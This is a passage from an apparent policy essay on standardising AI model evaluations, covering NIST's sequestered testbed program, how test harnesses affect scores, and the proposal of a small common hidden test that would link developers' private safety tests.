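NIST is trying a version of this in a new program, which it describes as using a sequestered testbed. Developers never see the test data, which makes it harder for them to train on the questions. The program starts with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It doesn't yet cover the risks that most model cards' safety sections focus on. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also runs its own evaluations and, according to NIST, tested the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

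Giving every model the same test still requires hard choices about how to run it. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed greatly between two harnesses, so an independent body would have to decide which harness counts. The International Network sensibly advises always scoring all models the same way, but letting prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do. For dangerous capabilities, this means giving each developer's model a serious attempt with suitable tools, which costs more and makes the tests less alike.

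Any single test will also become too easy, and it covers only what its designers thought of. Developers know their own models best and often discover new kinds of failure first. If they put all their effort into one official test, everyone would learn less about anything it doesn't cover.

Common reporting keeps this variety of tests, but no field on the list measures a test's difficulty. Even if ten companies documented their jailbreak tests perfectly, readers couldn't tell from the results which model is hardest to jailbreak.

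Private tests and a common test work better together. With eight developers, running every company's private test on every company's latest model would take 64 evaluations, and each company would have to hand over its questions. Running one common test on those models would take only eight evaluations. Each developer's models would have scores on both the common test and the developer's own tests, so an analyst could use the common test to link the private ones, provided that the tests measure the same thing. If a company's private test shows a large improvement and the common test shows none, researchers would know which results to investigate.

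The common test could be small, with a few hundred hidden questions or attacks for each main risk. The independent body would replace some of them every year but keep enough to make results comparable across years. Participation matters more than the test's size, so companies should agree to publication before testing starts. If they can withdraw after seeing their results, the common test will have the same selective gaps as the model cards.
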